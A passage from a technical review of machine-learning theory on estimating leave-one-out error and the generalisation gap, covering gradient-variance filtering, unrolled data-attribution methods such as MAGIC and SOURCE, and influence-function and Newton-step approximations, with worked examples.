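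Other methods accelerate grokking. *Fast Generalization after Interpolation via Critically Damped Momentum Optimization* (2026) cites several, including Grokfast, which amplifies slowly varying gradients, and the optimiser Muon. Litman and Guo's fivefold speed-up is over AdamW, so it doesn't show whether their rule improves on these alternatives. No independent replication seems to have appeared.

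### How noise passes the test

For a fresh batch, μₖ² − σₖ²/(b − 1) is an unbiased estimate of Gₖ², the squared population gradient. The estimated improvement for the whole step is unbiased only if all the factors qₖ and pₖ are chosen without using the batch. But the rule uses the same batch to set qₖ, so it keeps the parameters whose estimates happen to be high.

Suppose that a parameter's true gradient is zero and the noise is Gaussian. In large batches, about 32 per cent of such parameters have a batch mean more than one standard error from zero and so pass. These parameters have the largest noise in their batch means and account for 80 per cent of the expected growth in the generalisation gap on the batch, so blocking the other 68 per cent reduces that growth by only 20 per cent. Averaged over all parameters with zero true gradient, passing and blocked, the rule's estimate of the improvement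 is about 0.48 times the variance of the batch mean, while the true improvement is zero.

Even without this selection effect, blocking a parameter cannot lower the expected population risk to first order, though it can reduce the gap between training and population risk. On average, updating any parameter with a fresh batch lowers the population risk by ηpₖGₖ² to first order. Gₖ² cannot be negative, so a negative estimate is always a sampling error. Litman and Guo say that updating a parameter that fails the test can raise the population risk to first order. This is true for a single batch, because its gradient may have the wrong sign, but not on average.

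Any benefit on fresh data must therefore come from the second-order term, through which noisy steps raise the risk. Whether blocking helps depends on the curvature, which the rule does not use. For a single parameter whose step size times curvature is 0.1, deciding in advance to leave it unchanged helps only if Gₖ² is below about 5 per cent of the variance of the batch mean.

### Running averages and reused examples

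The 32 per cent figure applies to the derived rule, not to the Adam version, which compares the running mean m with the variance of single-batch gradients. With Adam's usual decay rate of 0.9 and independent batches, m has about one nineteenth of that variance. If a = 1, a parameter with zero true gradient passes only when m is at least about 4.5 of its own standard deviations from zero, which happens about eight times in a million. If a = b/(n − b), with batches of 500 from 50,000 examples, the threshold is 0.45 standard deviations and 65 per cent of such parameters pass. The test can therefore be very strict or very lenient depending on a, although λ can still make the steps small.

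The strict version would block much genuine learning. In the ResNet-50 experiment, C was between 20 and 40 while the network was learning from real images. With batches of 256, this means that the squared mean gradient was only 10 to 20 per cent of the batch variance, averaged over the network. A parameter with this ratio would usually fail the test at a = 1.

A further weakness of the estimate s is that it tracks variation between examples only if the parameters move little from one batch to the next. If a large step size makes a parameter bounce from one side of a valley to the other, its gradient keeps changing sign, and these changes enter s as noise. Blocking the parameter then damps the oscillation, which may speed up training for reasons unrelated to generalisation. When gradients change quickly, Litman and Guo suggest computing the exact variance within each batch, which requires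 an extra backward pass per step.

The derivation also requires fresh batches, even when a = b/(n − b). The rule's most striking result is on modular division, which has only about 2,300 training pairs. Training for 5,950 steps must reuse those pairs, so the theorem doesn't cover this result.

In the coin example, when training repeatedly uses the same 100 tosses, the derived rule acts as a form of early stopping, which helps when the data contain only noise but does harm when there is a strong pattern to learn. With a fair coin, full-batch training begins only if at least 56 tosses fall on the same side, which happens in 27 per cent of samples, and it stops when w is still about 0.1 short of the sample mean. With small steps, the expected excess risk (the population risk above its minimum) is then 0.0008, compared with 0.0050 after full training. If the coin lands heads 80 per cent of the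 time, training stops about 0.08 short of the sample mean, and the expected excess risk is about 0.007, compared with 0.003 after full training.

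## Adding up the effect of one example over a whole training run

The one-step formula gives the effect of leaving an example out of a single gradient step. Over a whole run, SGD uses the example many times, and each later step acts on the change caused by earlier uses. An expansion in the example's weight accounts for both.

### How the effect builds up

Suppose the example z has weight 1 − λ throughout training, so that λ = 1 removes it. Let vₜ be the derivative of the parameters wₜ with respect to λ at λ = 0. To first order, vₜ is the change in the parameters at step t that removing z would have caused.

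Each SGD step subtracts ηₜ times the average gradient of a batch of b examples. Changing λ affects this step in two ways. If z is in the batch, its gradient gₜ = ∇ℓ(wₜ; z) counts for less, which adds (ηₜ/b)gₜ to vₜ. SGD also computes all the batch's gradients at slightly different parameters, which changes their average by Hₜvₜ, where Hₜ is the Hessian of the batch's average loss. Together,

vₜ₊₁ = (I − ηₜHₜ) vₜ + (ηₜ/b) mₜ gₜ,

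where I is the identity matrix and mₜ is the number of times z occurs in the batch. Starting from v₀ = 0, this adds up to

v_T = Σₜ (ηₜ/b) mₜ (I − η_{T−1}H_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) gₜ.

Each use of z contributes a gradient, and the product in front of it gives the combined effect of all later steps on that gradient. The estimated rise in the loss on a test point x is ∇ℓ(w_T; x)·v_T, and setting x = z gives the self-influence of z. The recursion resembles the paired-run argument of Hardt and colleagues, but uses the actual curvature along the run instead of the worst-case factor 1 + ηβ.

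In this version, removing z leaves its place in the batch empty. If the other examples share its weight instead, as in the one-step calculation, then (b/(b − 1))(gₜ − ḡₜ) replaces gₜ, where ḡₜ is the batch's average gradient.

### What the products do to the coin

For the coin, the Hessian is 1 and η is 0.1, so every factor in the product is 0.9. Under full-batch descent, each step adds 0.001 to the average self-influence, and each later step removes 10 per cent of what has built up.

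| Steps T | Sum without the products | Sum with the products | True expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.0065 | 0.0065 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

The sum with the products is exact here because the Hessian is constant. After full training, deletion adds an extra 0.00005 to the gap, which the sum leaves out because it is a second-order term.

The products also correct the one-step formula's error on reused data, where it predicted that the fully trained coin's gap would rise by another 0.001. In the recursion, the new step still adds 0.001, but it also removes 10 per cent of the accumulated 0.010, so the total stays at 0.010. The recursion does not need fresh batches, because vₜ already includes the effect of earlier uses of the example.

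In a network, the curvature differs between directions. Later steps soon erase an example's effect in directions of high curvature, but they take about 69,000 steps to halve it where the curvature is 0.0001 and the step size is 0.1. The effect grows in directions of negative curvature.

### Retracing the run

Computing v_T separately for every training example would take too long. Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, instead work backwards from one test point. Their method, SGD-influence, starts with the vector u = ∇ℓ(w_T; x) and goes through the training steps from last to first. At each step it adds (ηₜ/b)u·gₜ to the score of every example in the batch, where gₜ is that example's gradient, and then replaces u by u − ηₜHₜu. One backward pass therefore gives the estimated effect of every training example on one test point. Software can compute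 Hₜu without forming the Hessian, so the pass takes computation of the same order as training.

The main obstacle is memory, because the pass needs the parameters from every step. For a model with 120 million parameters trained for 10,000 steps, storing them as 32-bit numbers takes about 4.8 terabytes. For larger models, Hara and colleagues considered unrolling only the last epoch. In the coin example, the last 10 of 100 steps account for 65 per cent of the gap, but in flatter directions the last few steps would miss much more of it.

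Hara and colleagues checked their estimates on sets of 200 examples, small enough to rerun SGD without each example in turn, and report that the method identified the influential examples accurately. Their error bounds are less reassuring. For strongly convex losses and an example used once, the bound always exceeds the largest effect that removing the example could have, so an estimate of zero would also satisfy it. For non-convex losses with steps proportional to 1/√T, the bound grows exponentially in √T, though it is zero if the Hessian is constant.

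### Dropping or averaging the products

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, proposed a simpler sum, TracIn:

Σₜ (ηₜ/b) mₜ ∇ℓ(wₜ; x)·gₜ.

TracIn leaves out the products and uses the test gradient at each step instead of the final one. In practice, it evaluates the dot products only at a few saved checkpoints, assuming that training uses every example once between checkpoints. It needs no Hessians, but it may miss important changes in the gradients between checkpoints. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) adds that the method can overestimate the influence of outliers with very large gradients.

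For the fully trained coin, the average TracIn score of a toss on its own loss is about 0.1, ten times the gap. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) explains that TracIn keeps the training set fixed and follows changes over time. With one example per batch, the scores of all the training examples add up, to first order, to the total fall in the test loss. TracIn thus divides the progress of the actual run among the examples. An example's share can differ from the effect of leaving it out on the final loss, because later steps might have made the same progress without it.

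Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, approximate the products instead of dropping them. Their method, SOURCE, divides training into segments and treats the step size η, the average Hessian H and the example's average gradient g as constant within each one. A segment of K steps then contributes

(1/n)(I − e^(−ηKH)) H⁻¹ g,

and each later segment multiplies this by its own e^(−ηKH). For the coin, one segment gives gaps of 0.00095, 0.0063 and 0.0100 after 1, 10 and 100 steps, close to the exact values. In a single long segment the exponential disappears, leaving essentially the influence-function formula for a fully trained model.

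SOURCE estimates an average over the random order of the data, so it does not require a record of when training used each example. It also handles models trained first on one dataset and then on another. The second stage's exponential gives the share of a first-stage example's effect that survives. Bae and colleagues tested SOURCE on models of up to 120 million parameters. They used six checkpoints, so SOURCE took six times as much computation as influence functions with the same approximate Hessian. It predicted the results of retraining better than earlier methods did.

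They also found that an accurate Hessian mattered. Hydra, an earlier method, sets every Hessian to zero and so drops the products. SOURCE approximates the Hessian without negative curvature, which keeps the calculation stable. But under this approximation, later segments can only preserve or shrink an effect, so SOURCE cannot represent a run in which a small difference grows.

### The exact derivative in large models

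*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the derivative without approximating the products. For plain SGD this is the same quantity as SGD-influence, but MAGIC also handles optimisers such as Adam and needs far less memory. It saves only a few states and reruns training steps to recover the others. For T training steps, this takes memory for about log T states and as much computation as T + T log T training steps. In practice, each test point takes 3 to 5 times as much computation as training the model. *GUILD* (2026) uses the same method to guide data collection for imitation learning.

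| Method | Products of later steps | Saved from training | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD-influence | Kept | Parameters at every step | Of the order of one training run per test point |
| TracIn with checkpoints | Dropped | A few checkpoints | Gradients at each checkpoint |
| SOURCE | Averaged within segments | Six checkpoints in the experiments | Six times that of influence functions |
| MAGIC | Kept | About log T states | 3–5 training runs per test point |

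To test MAGIC, Ilyas and Engstrom removed random subsets of the training data, retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and compared the predicted test losses with the actual ones. With 1 per cent of the data removed, the rank correlation was 0.96 for ResNet-9, a small image network, on CIFAR-10, and 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, fine-tuned on instructions. Earlier methods reached only about 0.25 on CIFAR-10 and did no better than chance on Gemma-2B. MAGIC's predicted losses were also close to the actual losses in absolute terms. They became less accurate as more data was removed, as expected of a first-order approximation.

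These tests removed hundreds of examples at once and measured the loss on separate test points. Estimating the leave-one-out error with MAGIC is less practical, because each training example becomes a test point and needs its own backward pass. For n examples, that takes as much compute as 3n to 5n training runs, whereas retraining without each example takes only n runs.

Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduce the computation needed for many test points. A backward pass that starts from a weighted sum of test gradients returns the same weighted sum of the test points' scores. Their two algorithms, MAGE and SPELL, choose a small number of informative sums and reconstruct the individual scores from them. Both run an extra forward calculation after each backward pass. MAGE aims for small total error, while SPELL gives all test points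 equal importance. On ResNet-9 and a language model with 92 million parameters, each outperformed existing methods at its own aim with the same number of passes.

The generalisation gap depends only on the average self-influence, which can be estimated using random signs. One multiplies each training example's final gradient by a random sign, adds up the results and starts a backward pass from the sum. Multiplying each example's resulting score by the same sign and adding up again gives an unbiased estimate of the total self-influence, because the effects of examples on one another cancel on average. For the fully trained coin, one estimate has a standard deviation of about 1.4 times the gap, whatever n is. Averaging about 200 passes would reduce the standard deviation to 10 per cent of the gap. With MAGIC, those passes would take as much compute as 600 to 1,000 training runs, which is far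 less than 50,000 retrainings but still far more than using a test set.

### Following outputs instead of parameters

Litman and Guo study gradient flow, the limit of full-batch gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, and describe the whole run in terms of the network's outputs. Let g(t) be the vector of derivatives of the training loss with respect to the outputs on the training examples at time t. For squared loss, these are the prediction errors divided by n.

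Correcting the output on one example also moves the output on another, in proportion to the dot product of the two outputs' gradients with respect to the parameters. The matrix K(t) of these dot products is called the tangent kernel. The slopes then follow

dg/dt = −B(t)K(t)g(t),

where B(t) is the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs. Solving this equation gives a matrix P(t) with g(t) = P(t)g(0), which plays a similar role to the products above. If K_Q(t) contains the dot products between test and training outputs, the test outputs change over the run by

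−G g(0), where G = ∫₀ᵀ K_Q(t)P(t) dt.

Each column of the whole-run operator G shows how the initial error on one training example contributes to the final test outputs. In the coin example, every entry is 1 − e^(−T), where T is now the total training time, so the final guess is (1 − e^(−T))z̄.

The formula stays exact when the tangent kernel changes during training, a case that older fixed-kernel theories don't cover. In one experiment the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its initial size, and a linear predictor built from the run's operators matched the test movements with a correlation of 0.991 and a relative error of 0.165. But the formula is exact only for a run that has already taken place, and replacing a training example changes the run and therefore G.

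Litman and Guo's lemma on replacement splits the resulting change in the test outputs into two parts. The first is the change in the initial errors, passed through the original operator. The second is the difference between the two runs' operators, applied to the new initial errors. The second part is zero for the coin because its operator does not depend on the tosses. For a network it can be large, and computing it requires training on the changed dataset.

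To avoid retraining, Litman and Guo use the derivative with respect to an example's weight, which is the recursion above in continuous time. The resulting formula for self-influence needs only one run but is approximate, while the exact formula needs a second run. Their equations start from a different gradient for each test point, so a single backward solution gives the effects on only one test point, although they write that it gives the effects of all the examples on one another.

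Gradient flow uses every example all the time, so none of the data is fresh. Because each example has already affected the parameters, the kernel and the remaining errors, the whole-run effect cannot be built from separate leave-one-out steps. The exact identity for self-influence still holds, because it compares complete runs from a starting point chosen without the data.

### When a small change sends training elsewhere

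With a non-convex loss, the derivative can be a poor guide to what removing or replacing an example actually does. Suppose the coin's loss is

ℓ(w; z) = ¼(w² − 1)² − 0.1zw,

which has valleys near w = 1 and w = −1 and a ridge near 0, where training starts. With 51 heads and 50 tails, full-batch descent ends near 1. Replacing one head by a tail reverses the majority and sends training to −1. For small steps, the derivative gives these predictions for the effect of the replacement on w:

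| Position of the original run | Predicted change in w | Actual change in w |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.198 | −0.200 |
| 0.5 | −0.75 | −1.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.34 | −1.80 |
| End of training | −0.001 | −2.00 |

At first the products grow and the prediction is accurate, because the two runs do move apart. The prediction fails as the runs settle into different valleys of the loss. By the end, the derivative describes only a slight shift of the valley floor and predicts that the loss on the replaced head will rise by 0.0001, but it actually rises by 0.2.

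Averaged over datasets, the self-influence given by the final derivative is still only 0.00005, while the expected generalisation gap is 0.0080. Nearly the whole gap comes from the 16 per cent of datasets with a majority of one toss, where replacing one toss can change which valley training ends in.

Experiments on language models also show failures over long runs. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (*MathaMAGICal*, 2026) trained models with 86 and 152 million parameters from scratch on web text and arithmetic. Over the smaller model's 30,518 steps, the vector in MAGIC's backward pass grew by 0.4 to 0.5 per cent per step. At that rate, a number of ordinary size exceeds the range of 32-bit arithmetic after about 20,000 steps, and 44.7 per cent of the scores did overflow. Limiting the vector's length kept the scores finite, but their rank correlations with retraining were only 0.22 and 0.17 in two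 runs, neither clearly different from chance. Because this limit changes the derivative, the low correlations don't show how well the exact derivative would predict the results of retraining. However, the exact derivative would also be useless if it predicted enormous changes in loss.

The method worked well over short stretches, with a median correlation with retraining between 0.86 and 0.99 for four stretches of 100 steps in the larger model. On the same tests, a dot product of gradients at a single checkpoint, the simplest relative of TracIn, had almost no correlation with retraining. This supports following the run step by step, but the dot product also ignores the optimiser, which may account for some of the difference.

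In the smaller model, the correlation fell to −0.08 when a stretch lasted 400 steps. Growth of 0.5 per cent per step would multiply an effect only about sevenfold over 400 steps, so numerical overflow is an unlikely cause. Smaller batches also reduced the correlation, but Lee and colleagues changed the batch size and the number of steps together, so their results do not show which mattered more.

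MAGIC predicts well elsewhere, even though Kwok and colleagues found that changing one weight of an image network at the start of training can lead it to a different solution. This is partly because Ilyas and Engstrom restrict the method to training procedures whose derivative changes smoothly with the data weights. Many standard procedures do not qualify without modification. One remedy is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as the starting point, which fits Kwok and colleagues' finding that the same change has much less effect slightly later in training. The derivative then omits the influence of the data used in those first steps, when training may be most sensitive to it.

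Even accurate scores may apply only to the run they were computed for. When Lee and colleagues scored the same blocks of text in runs with different random seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rankings correlated at only −0.01 to 0.09. The exchange identity averages over the random choices in training as well as over datasets, so one run's derivative is not enough to estimate the expected gap, even if it is correct for that run. Averaging over seeds would help with ordinary variation between runs, but not in the two-valley example, where every run of full-batch descent is identical and the derivative misses almost the whole gap.

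## Estimating leave-one-out error from the final model with one Newton step

Unrolling needs a record of the training run. If training ends at the unique minimum of its objective, the final parameters don't depend on the path training took, and the gradients and Hessians at those parameters are enough to estimate the leave-one-out error.

### An exact shortcut for linear regression

Linear regression predicts a number y from d features x by the product w·x, and chooses w to minimise Σ(yⱼ − w·xⱼ)². Let eᵢ be the residual yᵢ − w·xᵢ of the trained model on example i. The leverage of that example is

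hᵢ = xᵢᵀ (Σⱼ xⱼxⱼᵀ)⁻¹ xᵢ,

the rate at which the prediction at xᵢ moves when its own label yᵢ changes. Leverages lie between 0 and 1 and add up to d, so their average is d/n. The residual on example i of the model trained without it is exactly

eᵢ/(1 − hᵢ).

To prove this, we train without example i and let q be the resulting model's prediction for that example. We then put the example back with the label q in place of yᵢ. The model fits that label perfectly, so the minimum doesn't move and the prediction is still q. Changing the label from q to yᵢ moves the prediction by hᵢ(yᵢ − q). The full model's residual is therefore (1 − hᵢ)(yᵢ − q), and dividing by 1 − hᵢ gives the left-out residual yᵢ − q. The proof also works with a penalty λ‖w‖², provided we add λ times the identity matrix inside the inverse.

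Suppose four examples have x = 1 and y = 1, and a fifth has x = 4 and y = 2. The best single weight is 12/20 = 0.6. The fifth example has a residual of −0.4 and a leverage of 16/20 = 0.8, so its left-out residual is −0.4/(1 − 0.8) = −2. Retraining without that example gives the same residual, since the weight becomes 1 and the prediction 4. Each of the other four has a leverage of 0.05, and its residual rises only from 0.40 to 0.42 when it is left out. The mean squared error is 0.16 in training and 0.94 with each example left out in turn, and nearly all of the difference comes from the fifth example because of its high leverage.

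### Influence functions and Newton steps

Now let ŵ minimise any smooth training objective, with or without a penalty. Write gᵢ and Hᵢ for the gradient and Hessian of the loss on example i at ŵ, and H for the Hessian of the whole objective, averaged over the n examples. Give example i the weight 1 − λ, as in unrolling. At the new minimum w(λ), n times the gradient of the full objective must equal λ∇ℓ(w(λ); zᵢ). Differentiating this condition at λ = 0 gives nH w′(0) = gᵢ. If we extend that rate of change to λ = 1, we get the influence-function estimate

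w₋ᵢ ≈ ŵ + (nH)⁻¹gᵢ.

The other estimate removes the example completely and approximates what remains. At ŵ the remaining objective has gradient −gᵢ and Hessian nH − Hᵢ, before dividing by n. A Newton step jumps to the minimum of the second-order Taylor expansion, which gives

w₋ᵢ ≈ ŵ + (nH − Hᵢ)⁻¹gᵢ.

The two formulas differ only in whether the Hessian still includes the example. Beirami, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2017), in *On Optimal Generalizability in Parametric Learning*, proved that the Newton estimate is exact when the objective is quadratic, so the leverage formula is a special case of it. In linear regression, the influence function multiplies a residual by 1 + hᵢ, the first two terms of the series 1 + hᵢ + hᵢ² + … for the exact factor 1/(1 − hᵢ). For the fifth point above, it predicts a left-out residual of −0.72, while the true value is −2. The difference is slight when leverage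 is low. For the fully trained coin with 55 heads, the Newton step gives the exact guess without one head, 0.0909, and the influence function gives 0.0910.

The Newton estimate can use the same matrix inverse for every example when the loss depends on the parameters only through w·x, as it does in many models, including logistic regression. Hᵢ is then a number cᵢ times xᵢxᵢᵀ, so the Newton step is the influence-function step divided by 1 − hᵢ, where hᵢ = cᵢxᵢᵀ(nH)⁻¹xᵢ. Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018) use this formula in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error* to compute all n estimates.

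### A trace formula for the gap

To first order, leaving out example i raises the loss on it by gᵢᵀ(nH)⁻¹gᵢ. If C = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ is the second-moment matrix of the per-example gradients, averaging over the training set gives

generalisation gap ≈ tr(H⁻¹C)/n.

Without a penalty, the gradients average to zero at ŵ, so C is also their covariance matrix. The formula resembles η tr Σ/n, the amount the gap grows in one step on fresh examples, but has H⁻¹ in place of the step size η. Full training moves the parameters further in directions of low curvature, so the same gradient variance produces a larger gap in those directions.

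For the coin with 55 heads, H is 1 and C is 0.99, so the estimate is 0.0099. Beirami and colleagues' version divides by n − 1 instead of n and gives 0.0100, which is the true expected gap.

Statisticians derived the same expression in a different way. Takeuchi's information criterion of 1976 adds tr(H⁻¹C)/n to the training loss when that loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the data. If the model class contains the true distribution, C and H agree in large samples, so the trace is d. The criterion is then the training loss plus d/n, which is Akaike's better-known criterion up to scaling. Stone showed in 1977 that, under the same condition, choosing a model by leave-one-out error is equivalent in large samples to choosing it by Akaike's criterion.

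The coin example shows what happens when the condition fails. Its loss corresponds to a normal distribution with variance 1. A fair coin also has variance 1, so both corrections come to 0.01. A coin that lands heads 80 per cent of the time has variance 0.64 and a gap of 0.0064. Takeuchi's correction falls to match this gap, but Akaike's stays at 0.01.

### Accuracy with few parameters

The error of the Newton estimate depends on how much the Hessian changes between the two minima. Suppose the average loss without example i has curvature at least c in every direction, and its Hessian changes by at most M per unit of distance. Removing the example moves the minimum by at most ‖gᵢ‖/(cn). The Newton step is no longer than that, and over such a distance the Taylor expansion misstates the gradient by at most M‖gᵢ‖²/(2c²n²). Dividing by c turns this into an error in the parameters:

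error ≤ M‖gᵢ‖²/(2c³n²).

The effect being estimated is of order 1/n, so the relative error also shrinks like 1/n. Beirami and colleagues proved this rate for a fixed number of parameters, assuming that the estimates converge to a point where the population risk has positive curvature in every direction. Wilson, Kasy and Mackey (2020), in *Approximate Cross-validation*, proved a bound of the form above for any given dataset. They also showed that the leave-one-out errors computed from the influence function and from the Newton step differ by order 1/n².

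*A Swiss Army Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Giordano, Stephenson and colleagues, 2018) bounds the influence function's error directly. "Infinitesimal jackknife" is the older statistical name for this approximation. The error is of order 1/n² if no example's gradient grows with n, and of order 1/n if only the average squared gradient stays bounded. The second bound is of little use for a typical example, because the example's whole effect is also of order 1/n. In simulated logistic and Poisson regressions with 100 features, the approximation consistently underestimated the exact leave-one-out error, but the difference was small compared with the gap between either estimate and the training error.

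People often use leave-one-out error to choose the strength of a penalty. A small error in the estimate could change that choice a lot, because the curve of leave-one-out error against penalty strength can have several minima, even for a quadratic loss and penalty. Wilson and colleagues proved that, under some further conditions on the objective, minimising the approximate curve and minimising the exact one give parameter vectors within order 1/n of each other. The sampling error of the parameters is usually of order 1/√n, so the approximation adds little to it.

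These results need a smooth objective. The lasso, a penalty proportional to the sum of the parameters' absolute values, sets many parameters exactly to zero, where its Hessian does not exist. A common remedy is to apply the formulas only to the non-zero parameters, but this can fail if leaving out an example would change which parameters are zero. Wilson and colleagues give a one-parameter example in which the resulting error is about 1/(4n), a quarter of the unpenalised model's generalisation gap. They propose expanding only the loss and keeping the exact penalty. On three biological datasets, this was 14 to 27 times faster than exact leave-one-out, with relative errors below 2 per cent. Halving the penalty on one dataset raised the error to 13.7 per cent, because the objective had less curvature. *On the Accuracy of Approximate Leave-One-Out with Blockwise Nonsmooth Regularization in High-dimensions*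 (2026) extends part of the theory to other penalties with kinks, but a general bound on the Newton step's error is still missing.

### As many parameters as examples

Since leverages in unpenalised regression average d/n, the influence function becomes less accurate as the number of parameters d approaches the number of examples n. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, derived error rates for logistic regression with Gaussian features. Deleting one random example moves the parameters by about √d/n. Up to logarithmic factors, the Newton estimate is off by d/n² on average and the influence function by d^(3/2)/n². The influence function's relative error is therefore about d/n, which matches the average leverage and is √d times the Newton step's relative error. Their proof assumes that d is much smaller than √n, though they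 expect similar rates beyond that range. It also replaces the assumption of curvature everywhere with a condition near the Newton step itself.

Beirami and colleagues compared the two estimates on a problem with more parameters than examples. They trained logistic regression to distinguish handwritten 2s from 3s, using 200 images with 400 features each.

| Penalty | Training loss | Loss on new data | Exact leave-one-out | Newton step | Influence function |
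|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.333 | 0.064 | 0.110 | 0.108 | 0.108 | 0.091 |
| 1.667 | 0.047 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.106 | 0.073 |
| 0.833 | 0.033 | 0.100 | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.056 |
| 0.208 | 0.014 | 0.106 | 0.126 | 0.126 | 0.027 |
| 0.052 | 0.005 | 0.122 | 0.155 | 0.153 | 0.011 |

The Newton estimate closely follows the exact leave-one-out error, and both are lowest at a penalty of 1.667, which is nearly the best choice for new data. The influence-function estimate falls with the training loss, so minimising it would lead to the weakest penalty, which gives the worst model in the table.

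The influence function failed worst on outliers. One image had a training loss of 0.087 and an exact leave-one-out loss of 8.55, which the Newton step estimated as 8.65 and the influence function as 0.22. The logistic loss explains why the influence function could not have come close. If the model assigns probability q to the wrong class, the slope of the loss with respect to the score w·x has size q, and the curvature is q(1 − q). The influence function therefore lowers the score in favour of the right class by hᵢ/(1 − q). For a confidently fitted image this is at most slightly more than 1, which can multiply a small loss by no more than about e ≈ 2.7. The Newton step also divides by 1 − hᵢ, so its change to the score has no such limit.

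With enough parameters, the influence function can miss the gap between training and leave-one-out error entirely. This happens in linear regression with a penalty of 0.01‖w‖² when the n inputs have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. Every leverage is then 0.990, and an example with target y has residual 0.0099y. The other examples carry no information about it, so leaving it out changes its prediction to 0 and its residual to y. Dividing the original residual by one minus the leverage gives exactly y, but the influence function gives only 0.02y. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the influence-function estimate also shrinks to zero, while the leverage formula still gives y.

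Rahnama Rad and Maleki proved that their estimate converges to exact leave-one-out error when n and d grow in proportion, even if d is larger than n. They assume Gaussian features, scaled so that predictions do not grow with d, and conditions on the derivatives of the loss and penalty. K-fold cross-validation can do badly in this setting because removing a whole fold makes the problem much harder. In their test with 250 examples and 1,000 features, it overestimated the error, and more so with fewer folds. *Error bounds in estimating the out-of-sample prediction error using leave-one-out cross validation* (2020) supports using exact leave-one-out error as the target by showing that it estimates population risk well in high dimensions.

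Stephenson and Broderick (2019), however, found in *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees* that the approximations became sharply less accurate as the dimension grew, and that all but one of the proposed remedies were unusable. The exception works when most of the parameters are zero, because its error and running time then depend on the number of non-zero parameters. A theorem about the limit of large n and d does not rule out poor results on particular datasets, so it is worth checking the approximation against a few retrainings.

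### Rescaling the influence function

To predict the effect of deleting a group of examples, the Newton method needs a new Hessian for each group, whereas influence functions just add up the influences of the individual examples. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) instead computes the Newton step for each example separately and adds up the steps. In logistic regression, this amounts to dividing each influence by 1 − hᵢ. For a single example, the result is identical to the Newton estimate, so the method offers nothing new for leave-one-out error, but for groups it corrects most of the underestimate from influence functions with almost no extra computation.

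Tests of the rescaled predictions used logistic regressions trained on features from images, text and sound, with between 0.1 and 5 per cent of the examples removed. One problem had 2,048 features and 1,800 examples. The rescaled predictions were usually close to the results of retraining, while ordinary influence functions typically underestimated the effect of removal. The two methods agreed when the penalty was strong or when examples far outnumbered features. If all examples have similar leverage, rescaling multiplies every influence by about the same number, which explains why ordinary influence functions often rank groups of examples correctly even when their values are much too small. They also ranked groups incorrectly on photographs of cats and dogs.

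Adding up separate steps ignores overlap between the effects of the deleted points. Suppose the regression above contains two copies of the point with x = 4 and y = 2. Each has a leverage of only 0.44, because the other copy also constrains the prediction at x = 4. Deleting both changes the residual there from −0.22 to −2, but adding up the influence function's steps gives −0.42, and adding up the rescaled steps gives −0.58. Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem rules out such cases by assuming that different examples have nearly perpendicular gradients.

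### Models that stop before the minimum

Both estimates are derived by setting the gradient of the training objective to zero at ŵ. If training stops early, the gradient is not zero, and the formulas describe a minimum the model never reached. After one full-batch step on the coin with 55 heads, tr(H⁻¹C)/n is 0.0100, but the expected gap is 0.0010. After ten steps, the estimate is 0.0099 and the expected gap is 0.0065. Giordano and colleagues had this problem with a gene-expression model of about 39,000 parameters. Several standard optimisers stopped at points with large gradients, where the approximation worked poorly, so the team switched to a second-order method that converged properly.

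Luo, Ren and Barber's iterative approximate cross-validation (2023) follows the training run instead. Alongside the main parameters wₜ, it keeps an approximate leave-one-out model for every example. For full-batch descent, the difference uᵢ between that model and wₜ changes at each step according to

uᵢ ← (I − η(H − Hᵢ/n)) uᵢ + (η/n) gᵢ,

with the gradient and Hessians taken at wₜ. This is the recursion used in unrolling, except that the Hessian no longer includes the left-out example. If training converges, uᵢ settles at the Newton estimate, whereas unrolling settles at the influence function. For the coin after ten steps, the method gives 0.0065, as it should. Its drawback is memory, since it stores a full set of parameters for every training example.

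Early stopping also makes generalised cross-validation, a popular simplification of the leverage formula, inaccurate. This method replaces each leverage with the average leverage, so it needs only that average and the training error. Patil, Wu and Tibshirani proved in 2024 that for gradient descent on linear regression, the resulting estimate is generally wrong before convergence, even as the dataset grows. Exact leave-one-out error converges to the population risk at every stage of training.

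Dividing residuals by 1 − hᵢ can overestimate the left-out error after a single gradient step. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance 1, and there are as many independent standard Gaussian features as examples, with n large. One full-batch step of size 0.4 from zero, on half the mean squared error, gives w = (0.4/n) Σ xⱼyⱼ. Changing an example's label by 1 then changes its prediction by about 0.4, and the training error is 0.52. Generalised cross-validation gives 0.52/0.6² = 1.44, but the true error is 1.16. Dividing by 1 − hᵢ is right for a minimiser, where removing one example changes how closely the model fits all the others. In a single step from zero, the other examples contribute the same amount as before, so the correct left-out residual is eᵢ + 0.4yᵢ, which has mean square 1.16.

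### Influence functions in deep networks

Litman and Guo credit Koh and Liang with bringing influence functions to deep learning in 2017. A network's Hessian is too large to invert, so Koh and Liang used repeated Hessian–vector products to estimate the product of its inverse with a gradient. They also added a damping term δI to the Hessian, because it can have negative eigenvalues when the network has not reached a minimum. Their predictions agreed well with retraining for logistic regression and fairly well for a small convolutional network.

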